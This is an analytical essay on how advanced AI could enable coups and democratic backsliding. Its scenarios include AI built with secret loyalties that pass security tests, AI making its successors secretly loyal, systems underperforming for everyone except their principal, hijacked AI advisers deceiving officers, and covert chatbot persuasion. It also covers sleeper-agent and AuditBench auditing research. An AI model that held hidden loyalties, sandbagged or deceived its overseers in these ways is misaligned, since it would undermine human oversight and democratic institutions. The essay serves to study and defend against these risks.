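Suppose an army has ten brigades, and a coup succeeds if six support it. If every commander expects the coup to succeed, they all join and it does, but if they all expect it to fail, nobody joins and it fails. In a mature democracy, soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect the same of their colleagues, so a plotter has great difficulty convincing them that a coup would succeed. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they tended to happen in countries that combined elements of democracy and autocracy.

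Suppose that four of the ten brigades are machines that obey any order the plotter gives. He then needs only two human commanders to join him, and every commander knows this. With six such brigades he needs none. A military could therefore become vulnerable long before it was fully automated. But if five of the brigades were machines that never took part in a coup, the plotter could not reach six even if every human brigade joined him. Automation could make coups easier or nearly impossible, depending on whose orders the machines accept and which they refuse.

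### How much labour AI could supply

Davidson and colleagues are concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They estimate how much work such systems could do by 2030. Their starting point is a forecast by Epoch AI that the largest AI company will then have computing power equal to about 100 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. With the chips at 40 percent of their full capacity, this comes to roughly 10²³ operations per second. Estimates of the computation in a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI could do as much as a person with the same amount of computation, the company could run between

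10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million copies and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion copies.

A copy of an AI system could work all 8,760 hours of the year, roughly five times the 1,800 or so hours that the average American works. At that rate, the copies would be equivalent to about 5 million to 50 billion human workers.

The top of this range is 10,000 times the bottom, entirely because estimates of the brain's computation differ. Davidson and colleagues favour the upper end because they think recent progress in AI supports the lower estimates for the brain, and they expect AI researchers to get more work out of each chip. They also suggest that superior skill could multiply the total by ten or more.

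About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide. The AI workforce would be a quarter of that size at the bottom of the range and 2,500 times that size at the top. The claim that AI could put orders of magnitude more labour into military research than the whole world does today is therefore safe only towards the top of the range. The calculation also assumes that the company uses all its chips for this work, leaving none for paying customers. More researchers would not speed up everything, since weapons also need factories, materials and field tests. Davidson and colleagues expect robots to help with these as well. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 after mass production, but acknowledge that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks.

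### Singular loyalty

An AI system has a singular loyalty if its designers openly make it put the orders of one leader or a small group ahead of the law. A leader who staffed an institution with such systems would no longer have to earn anyone's support. This could enable a coup only if the institution had automated enough of its important work and the leader had persuaded or pressured it to put his orders first.

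Davidson and colleagues describe a military scenario in which tension with a rival power leads officials to buy robots that replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him, since he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first, and the robots sometimes carry out his illegal orders. In a similar scenario at an AI company, managers automate senior engineering work with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but the managers object that these would reduce productivity. The system will then carry out a legal but unethical order, such as one to build hidden loyalties into its successors.

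In the military scenario, leaders want obedient robots for ordinary reasons and may think of seizing power only once they have them. Even well-intentioned designers would struggle to specify exactly what the robots should do. If a president and a supreme court each declare the other's orders illegal, a robot has to obey one of them or do nothing, and doing nothing might decide the outcome. A robot would also be easier to deceive than a human officer, because it would have less information about what was happening around it. A plotter could use a powerful AI adviser to search for a legal argument that the robots would accept, even if human soldiers would dismiss it.

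Military AI systems already follow instructions without judging them. As of 2025, according to Davidson and colleagues, militaries relied on human operators to ensure these systems were used legally. If a military removed the operators and changed nothing else, it would lose that legal check. This part of the argument assumes neither a secret plot nor superhuman intelligence.

### Secret loyalty

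A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one actor while it appears to serve its stated purpose. Kwon and colleagues, in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, specify that someone must have caused the disposition intentionally, and they use "principal" for the person or organisation that benefits. They distinguish loyalties by how often they become active and by how freely the system chooses what to do. These range from a system that performs one fixed action in response to one cue to a system that looks for chances to help its principal in every interaction and decides for itself how. Davidson and colleagues reserve the term for systems that pursue their principal's interests flexibly, so some experiments on "secret loyalty" involve something much weaker than their definition requires.

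They worry most about a chief executive who has replaced the company's researchers with AI systems that obey only him. He tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation does the same to its successor. Military contractors eventually use the company's AI to design autonomous robots. The robots pass every security test, enter service, and later carry out a coup for him. Testing the robots when the military buys them might be too late, because loyal systems inside the company could already have prepared them to pass.

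The plan requires that AI systems do nearly all of the company's research with few people watching. Auditors must also have weaker AI than the company or too little access to its models and training data, and the military must rely heavily on the company's products. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judge that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for a principal in this way, but may soon acquire them. In a later essay, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee writes that models already understand a principal's goals well enough, or soon will, and that the danger becomes serious once AI can train its own successors. He is least certain that a system could hide its loyalty, because developers can monitor its written reasoning and communications far more closely than anyone can monitor a human spy's.

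### What experiments have found

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues published an experiment on "sleeper agents", language models that behaved normally until a particular cue appeared. The hidden behaviour survived later safety training, so developers could no longer assume that such training removes hidden behaviour it doesn't reveal. But these models gave a fixed response to the cue and did not make plans on anyone's behalf.

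In July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 turned out to consult the stated views of the company's owner, Elon Musk, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and resulted from the model's knowledge of who had built it. Kwon and colleagues define a secret loyalty as intentional, so if xAI is right, this was not one. It still shows that a widely used model can favour one person without its users' agreement.

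Researchers have also created such loyalties on purpose. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, warns that people can already train them into open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Kwon and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave models narrow loyalties that took effect only under specific conditions. Auditors with a realistic level of access, who could test only the models' behaviour, failed to tell them from ordinary models. Direct questioning never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general form. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, it is still an open question whether anyone could build broader loyalties with current methods.

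Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested detection on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. At least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs with conversation alone, and in 58.0 percent with the best additional tool, which used another model to produce many varied prompts. Most of the improvement came from models whose training had made them easier to audit, and it largely disappeared for the most resistant group. Tools that examined the models' internal workings helped in some cases but did worse overall than the best prompting tools.

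A military that used this procedure to vet its robots would miss many hidden behaviours, even with a generous ten guesses per run. However, the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken, and real auditors could also inspect training data and the records of who had changed what. The results are good evidence that narrow loyalties are feasible and that questioning a model is a poor way to find them. They are much weaker evidence about whether auditors with equally capable tools could catch a highly capable scheming system.

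### Exclusive access

A few people have exclusive access when they can use the most capable AI systems while others have only weaker ones. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow in two ways. The number of frontier developers could fall as costs rise, as the leading developer uses its AI to speed up its research, or as a government merges competing projects on national security grounds. Fewer people within each developer could also have full access. Ordinary employees might lose permission to use the most dangerous capabilities or lose their jobs to AI, while the chief executive or a senior official might demand unrestricted use.

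A short lead could matter a lot if research accelerated. Davidson estimated a 40 percent chance that, in the four months after AI fully automates AI research, software improvements alone would produce three years of progress at recent rates. A rival four months behind would then face a gap like the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. But the estimate depends on how fast automated research would go, and Davidson and colleagues also list factors that could narrow a lead. More organisations had begun to train near-frontier models, less well-funded developers could often match a frontier model after one or two years, and thieves might steal the models.

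Outsiders might not know how far ahead the leading AI company was. Companies use their models internally for months before releasing them, and in April 2025 no law required them to disclose what those models could do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on this internal use, also warns that privileged access to highly advanced systems could let power concentrate undetected.

Exclusive access to advanced AI can help someone seize a state even if the state's army has no robots. In one scenario, a company automates its research and then its physical work, and builds a vast industrial base of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive has the robots manufacture thousands of tiny drones, which "neutralise key military and government officials" and then patrol the capital. Building a private army has always required many people,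 some of whom would reveal the plan, but an automated factory could do the work without them.

Another scenario requires a partly automated military. A government puts all AI development under its control, and only the president and a few officials can use the best hacking systems. When the legislature opposes the president, he hacks many of the army's robots at once, disables some and uses the others to impose martial law. A few shared vulnerabilities might be enough for this if a single leading AI project had designed most of the robots in a hurry. He could not do it if they ran on varied software with different flaws.

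### How the three combine

Each of these conditions makes the others easier to achieve. An executive whose AI researchers openly obey him can order them to build secret loyalties into other systems. Someone with exclusive access to a highly capable AI adviser can ask it how to get obedient systems into the army, and whether those already there would go along with a coup. A secretly loyal system can give its principal exclusive access to its full abilities by underperforming for everyone else or giving his opponents bad advice.

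Davidson and colleagues illustrate the combination with an imaginary American programme of 2030, Project Prometheus. The government centralises frontier AI and puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, so he consults an AI adviser that nobody else can use. It recommends making all future systems secretly loyal to him. No outside body has AI good enough to detect these loyalties, and the military soon fields drones, tanks and communication networks that serve Reeves. When the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves surrounds the White House with robots and declares himself head of state, and the military's leaders can't override the machines.

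At the start of the story, Reeves fears what others will do with his technology and has no ambition to rule. His motive is believable, but his plan has many steps and would fail if any of them went wrong. Colleagues might object while he still needs them, the government might keep a second AI project running, or the Pentagon might buy from someone else.

### Where the plan could fail

Generals have strong reasons to reject robots that obey one person, because those robots could replace or arrest them. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that militaries understand command structures and buy cautiously. But they expect competition to overcome this caution, because a military that waited might fall far behind if AI were improving weapons every few months, and because officials could dismiss the risk of a coup as speculative.

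Competition doesn't always defeat safeguards. Throughout the Cold War, the United States required two people to act together to launch a nuclear missile, despite the pressure to respond within minutes. But the rule constrained only the launch crews, and the president could order a launch on his own authority. Similar rules for autonomous forces would leave a military poorly protected against a rogue head of state, even though they would guard well against a rogue colonel.

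Rivals with equally good AI could block some routes to a coup. They could patch the flaws that a hacker would need, notice an unexplained build-up of robots, and expose secret loyalties in AI systems. Banerjee says models from different companies are unlikely to be loyal to the same person, so a government could have them check one another's work. He adds that there may be only about 25 principals to prioritize when testing for loyalty, and that investigators could look for the moment when a human tells an AI system to build the loyalty in. Discovery would probably stop that person from trying again. However, he puts the chance that one company will pull far ahead of the others above 50%, and then no rival would have equally good AI to check that company's systems.

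Equally capable AI gives the opposition much less protection against a head of state whose military robots already obey him openly, because he doesn't need better technology than they have. Singular loyalty in the armed forces therefore depends on fewer assumptions than the other routes. It requires advanced robots and a badly designed chain of command, but not a technical monopoly or hidden behaviour that survives years of testing.

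A would-be ruler might also fear the AI systems themselves. Davidson and colleagues note that if the systems were misaligned without his knowledge, they might help him take power and then take it from him. According to Banerjee, a system would have to resist attempts to change its values for a secret loyalty to survive later training, but then even the principal might be unable to correct it if it had learned the wrong loyalty. Training can have unexpected effects. Banerjee cites an experiment in which models trained to write insecure code also began to endorse violence and the enslavement of humans. He adds, however, that experiments with narrow secret loyalties have so far worked as intended.

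Even well-aligned robots might not obey someone plotting a coup. Davidson and colleagues think a military is unlikely to train its systems to take part in coups. More probably, the training would never address coups, and nobody would know whether the robots would obey an order to carry one out. A plotter would then be as unsure of the robots as the Soviet plotters of 1991 were of their commanders. Unlike them, he might be able to test copies of the software in thousands of simulated coups beforehand, if he had access to it and the systems did not recognise the tests. Armed forces could reduce this danger by denying the people who command the robots access to their software.

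These doubts would not deter everyone. People have attempted coups with poor odds and unreliable allies, and a leader who expected to go to prison after leaving office might accept a considerable risk of losing control to the AI systems.

### Autonomous forces in 2026

No military has yet replaced most of its soldiers with machines, but the United States is reorganising its forces around cheaper and more numerous ones. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to advance autonomous and robotic capabilities across all the services (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). An internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the command's start date, and the Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to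 firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The command's stated purpose is to help the United States fight wars with large numbers of affordable drones, which fall far short of the robot soldiers in the scenarios. Drones can kill officials and frighten crowds, but people still maintain and load them and plan their missions, and a new regime would need other people to occupy ministries and guard prisoners.

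The Pentagon wants to combine scattered drone programmes under a single four-star headquarters. This reorganisation matters more for coups than what the drones can do now. If one headquarters eventually controlled many brigades' worth of machines, a plotter would have fewer commanders to win over. However, each service will also set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*), which could preserve some division of control, depending on which headquarters can give orders directly to the machines.

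Congress also has a say because, according to Vincent, a new command of this kind requires legislation. The memo gives Pentagon officials until the end of December to discuss the necessary powers with Congress. It also says that if Congress doesn't act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Neither provision suggests any domestic purpose. But Congress would have most influence over the chain of command now, while people still operate the machines and the services still control their own drone programmes.

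Militaries have gone further with AI that gives advice. The potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023, according to Banerjee and Aarne. In 2026, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* said that frontier models were serving millions of military personnel on classified networks and helping to select targets in real operations.

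This makes another Forethought scenario more relevant to the near future than the robot armies. In it, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, though other suppliers exist. A few senior officers, convinced that the civilian government is endangering the country, use advanced hacking tools to take control of the adviser. They then use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. As Singh describes, the plotters would be trying to make the coup succeed by convincing others that it already had, but they would do so through a trusted source that reached the whole army within minutes. The deception would be harder to sustain if officers used several independent advisers, because conflicting reports would give them a reason to call one another before choosing a side.

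## How elected leaders could use AI to weaken democracy from within

An elected leader can gain much of the power a coup would give him without openly breaking with the constitution. He weakens the checks on him one at a time and presents each step as ordinary politics, so there is never a single moment when soldiers and officials must choose a side. Like a coup, this has always required many willing helpers, such as informers, prosecutors, friendly journalists and obedient civil servants, and AI could do part of their work.

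Each use of AI would weaken a different check. Surveillance makes it riskier to join a protest or talk to a reporter. Selective enforcement, which means applying valid laws mainly to the government's critics, erodes equality before the law. Persuasion can distort elections, and replacing civil servants with AI removes people who might refuse an order or leak it. Researchers have good data on surveillance and persuasion but know much less about AI's use in enforcement and the civil service. They also have to separate the effects of AI from a wave of democratic backsliding that began without it.

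### Backsliding without AI

Researchers who compare democracy across countries often rely on the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project. Typically five or more experts independently score each feature of a country's politics, such as press censorship. V-Dem combines many of these scores into a Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and covers both elections and the limits on elected leaders' power.

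*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. It found 44 countries becoming less democratic, up from 12 in 2005. The world's average democracy score has fallen back to its 1978 level when countries are weighted by population, and to its 1995 level when they are weighted equally.

V-Dem scored the United States at 0.79 in 2023, 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025, and the country's rank fell from 20th to 51st in 2025. The likely range for the 2025 score is 0.51 to 0.62, but even so, the 2025 drop was by far the country's largest in one year since the data begin in 1789. Of the 25,464 yearly scores for all countries, only 36 show a larger drop, and the largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year Germany invaded. According to Nord and colleagues, a decline of this size took more than four years in Hungary under Viktor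 Orbán and about a decade in India and Turkey.

Much of the fall in the American score comes from Congress. Its score for constraining the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while the courts' score fell from 0.90 to 0.84. Nord and colleagues report that President Trump cancelled or redirected spending that Congress had approved, dismissed inspectors general at 17 or more agencies, and issued orders against law firms that had represented his opponents. He signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws. None of these steps depended on AI. V-Dem updates its election scores only in election years, so those scores did not change, and the 2026 data will be the first to reflect the midterms.

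In a commentary published alongside the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators stand behind its data but consider some of its conclusions about global decline overstated. The average country's score fell only from 0.374 to 0.372 in 2025, and 175 of 179 countries showed no statistically significant change. But they agree with the report about the United States and call its fall the big story of the year.

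Other critics doubt the experts themselves. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked at indicators that need less judgement, such as how incumbents perform in elections, and found little evidence of global decline over the past decade. They suggest the experts may have become too gloomy, or leaders may have turned to subtler methods that these indicators miss. In a follow-up, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, they say they did not test the experts for bias and do not argue that any particular country has the wrong score. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, a reply based on surveys of experts on American democracy, reports that those who had worked for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than the rest.

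The American result therefore describes 2025 fairly reliably, though it depends on how much weight one gives to a passive legislature. Williams, in *American Backsliding?*, also names Congress as the main reason for V-Dem's low American scores. A Congress that defers to a president of its own party can stop after the next election, but a government that has built a system to watch its opponents may keep it for decades. Little and Meng's point about subtler methods also matters for AI, because a leader who used it to intimidate organisers one by one might not change the electoral law or, for some years, the election results.

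### Watching the opposition

In the regime's final years, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants in a country of about 16 million. Page (2026) calculates in *AI and democracy* that this was roughly one employee or informant for every 60 inhabitants. Using so many workers for spying is a heavy economic burden. Page points out that a state could instead assign an AI agent to every citizen to read messages, look for early signs of disloyalty, and issue warnings or report to the police.

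Protest restrains a government partly because a crowd offers anonymity. If the police can identify everyone in a photograph, they can visit the organisers before the next march, and people who would have joined have a reason to stay at home. Location records can also show which officials met which journalists.

The best evidence that this works comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020 with 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms. After unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province), its police bought more facial recognition in the next quarter, along with more high-resolution cameras.

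Measuring whether the purchases reduced unrest was harder, because police buy the technology where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which makes unrest more or less likely for reasons unrelated to AI. In a prefecture with an average stock of facial recognition, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With a stock one standard deviation above average, the same weather raised it by about 0.69, a quarter less. Where police had bought both AI and cameras, the reduction was about a half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools, so the reduction is unlikely to be due to better-run places buying more technology.

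The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because two of the four estimates for AI without cameras are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not think China owes its political stability mainly to AI. China was never a democracy, so the study shows that facial recognition can suppress protest but not that an elected leader could use it to escape accountability to voters.

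A later study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, comes closer to that question. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected data on international sales of surveillance AI and found that autocracies and weak democracies were the most likely buyers. They were especially likely to buy from China after unrest at home, and the purchases coincided with a broader decline in their institutions. This fits the idea that leaders use the technology to dismantle democracy, but a government that is already becoming more repressive will probably also buy surveillance equipment. The correlation therefore doesn't show that democracy would have lasted longer without the technology.

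### Why prediction can backfire

Surveillance can also backfire on the government that uses it. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, describe a "calibration dilemma" in any system that predicts who will cause trouble. Someone has to decide how suspicious a person must look before the system flags them. Lowering that threshold catches more real opponents but also flags more harmless people, who may then turn against the government.

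The problem is severe because serious opponents are rare. If 1,000 of a city's 10 million adults are organising protests, a system set to a low threshold might flag 900 of them, along with 1 percent of everyone else, or about 100,000 bystanders. At a high threshold, it might flag 400 organisers and 0.01 percent of everyone else, or about 1,000 bystanders. A police force that can detain only 5,000 people has to choose the high threshold, which leaves 600 organisers free.

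Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that more data and better engineering can't remove the dilemma, because citizens adapt by wearing masks, using coded language and moving to private chats, and local officials manipulate the figures that Beijing uses to judge them. They expect governments to swing between tightening control and suddenly loosening it. Their main example is China's "zero covid" policy, which local officials enforced rigidly for nearly three years. In November 2022, protesters across the country held up blank sheets of paper, and on 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules. But the protesters objected to lockdowns, not to whom an algorithm had flagged, so the episode is better evidence that excessive control provokes people than that prediction fails.

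The dilemma is real, but AI could make it much less severe. In the imaginary city, AI agents might read the messages of all 100,000 flagged bystanders and clear most of them before the police arrested anyone. False alarms can even help a ruler if they frighten people who have done nothing. The Chinese police reduced unrest with systems from the 2010s that surely made many mistakes. Elected leaders have more reason than dictators to avoid false alarms because wrongly accused people and their families can vote, but this protects people only while elections remain fair enough to remove the leader.

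### Selective enforcement and automated officials

Elected leaders could use AI to prosecute their opponents selectively for minor violations. Nearly everyone has broken a rule about taxes, permits or parking. A government with few inspectors can't check everybody, and if it tells them to check only its critics, the inspectors will know and may tell a reporter. AI could search everyone's records for violations, and a small office could then decide which ones to pursue. Each prosecution might be legally sound, and a judge who saw only one case would struggle to notice that all the defendants belonged to the opposition.

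Police in Florida have already used predictions to harass people within the law, or close to it. The Stimson Center's *Don’t Tread on Me* describes how officers repeatedly visited residents whom software had flagged as likely to commit crimes. A former officer said the policy was to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue", and residents received disproportionate fines for offences such as overgrown grass. The Tampa Bay Times exposed the practice in 2020, and a lawsuit stopped it in 2024. The officers were pursuing suspected criminals rather than political opponents, but the same method would work with a list of activists, and a president could serve a full term in the four years between the practice's exposure and its end.

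Automation also changes who makes political decisions. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, and they consider the estimate in sentencing and parole decisions. Its maker keeps the method secret, and Wisconsin's supreme court allowed its use while acknowledging that judges could not see how it worked. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute and the Technical University of Berlin found that the program favours jail over bail because it is designed to put more weight on preventing new offences than on avoiding unnecessary detention, a political choice that no legislature voted on.

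Suppose a ministry used a similar system to award licences, visas or benefits. A minister who wanted to disadvantage a hostile region would once have needed hundreds of officials to cooperate. With an automated system, he would need only one person to change a setting, and the change would apply to every case at once. The change might also leave a clearer record than a quiet word to a senior official, if someone outside the ministry could inspect the system.

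Leaders can also get rid of officials who object, but losing many experienced people normally makes a government less able to act. Nord and colleagues cite estimates that more than 300,000 employees left the American federal government in 2025. About 70 percent of the lawyers in the Justice Department's civil rights division left after the administration changed its priorities. If AI could do the work of those who leave, a leader could drive out every objector and still run the agencies.

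This is the least tested part of the argument. The closest evidence is again from China, where Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. Facial recognition evidently replaced some patrol officers. It is unclear whether AI could also replace the lawyers and administrators who most often obstruct unlawful orders, and they may be harder to replace than patrol officers.

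### Persuasion, open and hidden

A leader who can use AI to change voters' minds doesn't need to stop them from voting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, on how well AI persuades. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included four world debating champions, had time to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

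| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

In the fourth experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers did, compared with an unrelated conversation.

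AI's advantage came largely from volume. It replied within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. A conversation with unrestricted AI contained about 37 checkable claims, compared with 12 when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed it down. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. When the team surveyed people again five to ten months later, the shift that AI had produced had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

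Hackenburg and colleagues think this ability could concentrate influence even if everyone had equal access to it, because AI companies decide which positions their models argue for. But people in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot tries to influence users who came to it for something else.

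Researchers built an assistant comparable to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 of the voters into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and at the end of the eight weeks one of these two groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

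The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But this doesn't explain the whole gap. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If each of those additional people had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average shift would have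 been about 0.18 standard deviations (0.51 × 0.36), five times the actual shift.

A passing remark evidently persuades people much less than a sustained argument. Timing probably mattered too, since Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the hidden effect was 0.099 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues caution against treating that comparison as causal, but it fits the fading Hackenburg and colleagues observed.

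A government or company that secretly altered a chatbot's instructions could expect far less than 21 points. To get more than about one point, it would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, and either would make the manipulation easier to detect. Even with the restrained version, users rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it. When xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball in May 2025, newspapers soon reported it. Outsiders could also look for changes by asking a chatbot the same questions every week and comparing the answers.

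A shift of one point could still decide a close election, but Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a well-known candidate or a divisive issue. They chose basic income because few people hold firm views on it. Other features of the design may have made the measured effect too small. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to be more persuasive, and the participants knew they were in a study.

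They also tested only added arguments. A government might instead pressure companies to have their chatbots leave some things, such as a minister's corruption trial, out of answers about the news. Users could notice the omission only if they had read about the trial elsewhere. This makes independent journalism important, but Jackson and Woolley (2025) warn in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* that economic trends in media and technology are weakening independent journalism further.

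### Citizens with the same tools

AI could also strengthen some of these checks. Page suggests that citizens could use it to compare what politicians say with the evidence and with what those politicians said before, which now takes time and expertise. Politicians who expected to be checked instantly might make fewer dubious claims. He cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants in which people who used AI to research political questions became more accurate and better at telling true information from false. They gained about as much as people who used an ordinary internet search, so the experiment is evidence that AI can inform voters, but not that it does so better than search.

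Automated monitoring may also strengthen oversight. In 2016 Brazilian activists launched a program called Rosie, which examines the expense claims of members of parliament, too many for a few volunteers to read, and publishes the suspicious ones. Governments can help too. The Stimson Center cites Estonia, which gives citizens access to nearly all government documents, and Taiwan, where officials respond to the results of online policy debates. It doubts that either model would transfer easily to the United States, because both countries are small and face serious threats from abroad.

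All these uses depend on conditions that a hostile government could remove. Rosie can check only the claims it can obtain. Page adds that AI has to serve the individual user, and he relies on competition and transparency to stop companies from slanting their models' answers. A government also has tax files, police databases and the power to arrest people, which no citizen's assistant can match.

After misconduct is discovered, someone still has to act on it. The Stimson Center cites research by political scientists at Stanford, Dartmouth and the University of Pennsylvania, who found that American voters often fail to punish anti-democratic acts at the polls even when they disapprove of them. Most of what lowered the American score in 2025 was on the public record, and Congress could have investigated it without AI.

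## Whether governments or AI companies are the greater danger

The events of 2026 suggest that heads of government are a greater danger than AI companies for now, because they already command armies and police. But a president who no longer feared Congress would still need AI systems, and in 2026 private companies build and run nearly all of the best ones. Their leaders could supply him, refuse him or try to take his place. A company leader could become as dangerous as a head of government if his AI pulled far ahead of everyone else's, which has not happened yet. Anyone designing safeguards has to decide which danger to prioritize, because courts and divided military command restrain a president but do little about a company whose research no outsider can inspect.

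### What each candidate has and lacks

| Candidate | Controls | Lacks | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government in a democracy | Armed forces, police, tax records, power to regulate companies | Frontier models of the state's own; freedom from courts and elections | Courts, legislature, voters, officers and officials who refuse |
| Ruler of an autocratic state | The same forces with few legal limits; strong influence over domestic AI firms | The best chips; subordinates who are both able and loyal | Rival states, his own generals and officials |
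| Leader of an AI company | The best models, the staff who understand them, contact with a vast number of users | An army, police, legal authority | His government, rival companies, his board and employees, owners of rented data centres |
| Head of government and company leader together | Armed force and the best models | A reliable reason to trust each other | Courts and legislature, rival companies, other states |

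An alliance between a government and an AI company is dangerous because each supplies what the other lacks. The government is normally the strongest check on an ambitious company, and a company's refusal can hamper an ambitious president, but neither check works if the two agree. Outsiders may also struggle to tell a conspiracy from ordinary cooperation, such as the voluntary safety commitments that AI executives signed with President Trump in September 2026. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) criticised these commitments as self-regulation with the state's blessing.

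AI could help autocrats who need capable officials but fear that those officials will betray them. A general good enough to win a war is also well placed to lead a coup, so dictators have usually preferred loyal but mediocre officials and governed badly as a result. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an article he wrote with Bruce Schneier on two possible solutions. Software could watch officials for suspicious changes in their spending or meetings, without relying on informants with their own interests, or it could replace the officials. Gunitsky begins with a fable by Stanisław Lem in which a king merges himself with his capital so that nobody can betray him, but his own dreams conspire against him. A dictator who automated his police would likewise have to trust the machines or whoever maintained them.

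### Two rankings

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century and that developers solve alignment. More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and an elected leader joining forces with a leading AI company.

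Routes involving a company leader add up to about 8 percent, roughly a third of the total. That figure seems to cover leaders who act without a head of government, because nonplus explains it mainly by saying that a company would have to get past its own government. The government could notice the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

All these numbers are personal judgements. The wide ranges nonplus gives combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Small changes to the inputs of such a model can change its result a lot. A route with four steps has a 6 percent chance if each step has a 50 percent chance, but a 24 percent chance if each step has a 70 percent chance, and nobody can reliably tell 50 percent from 70 percent for events that have never happened.

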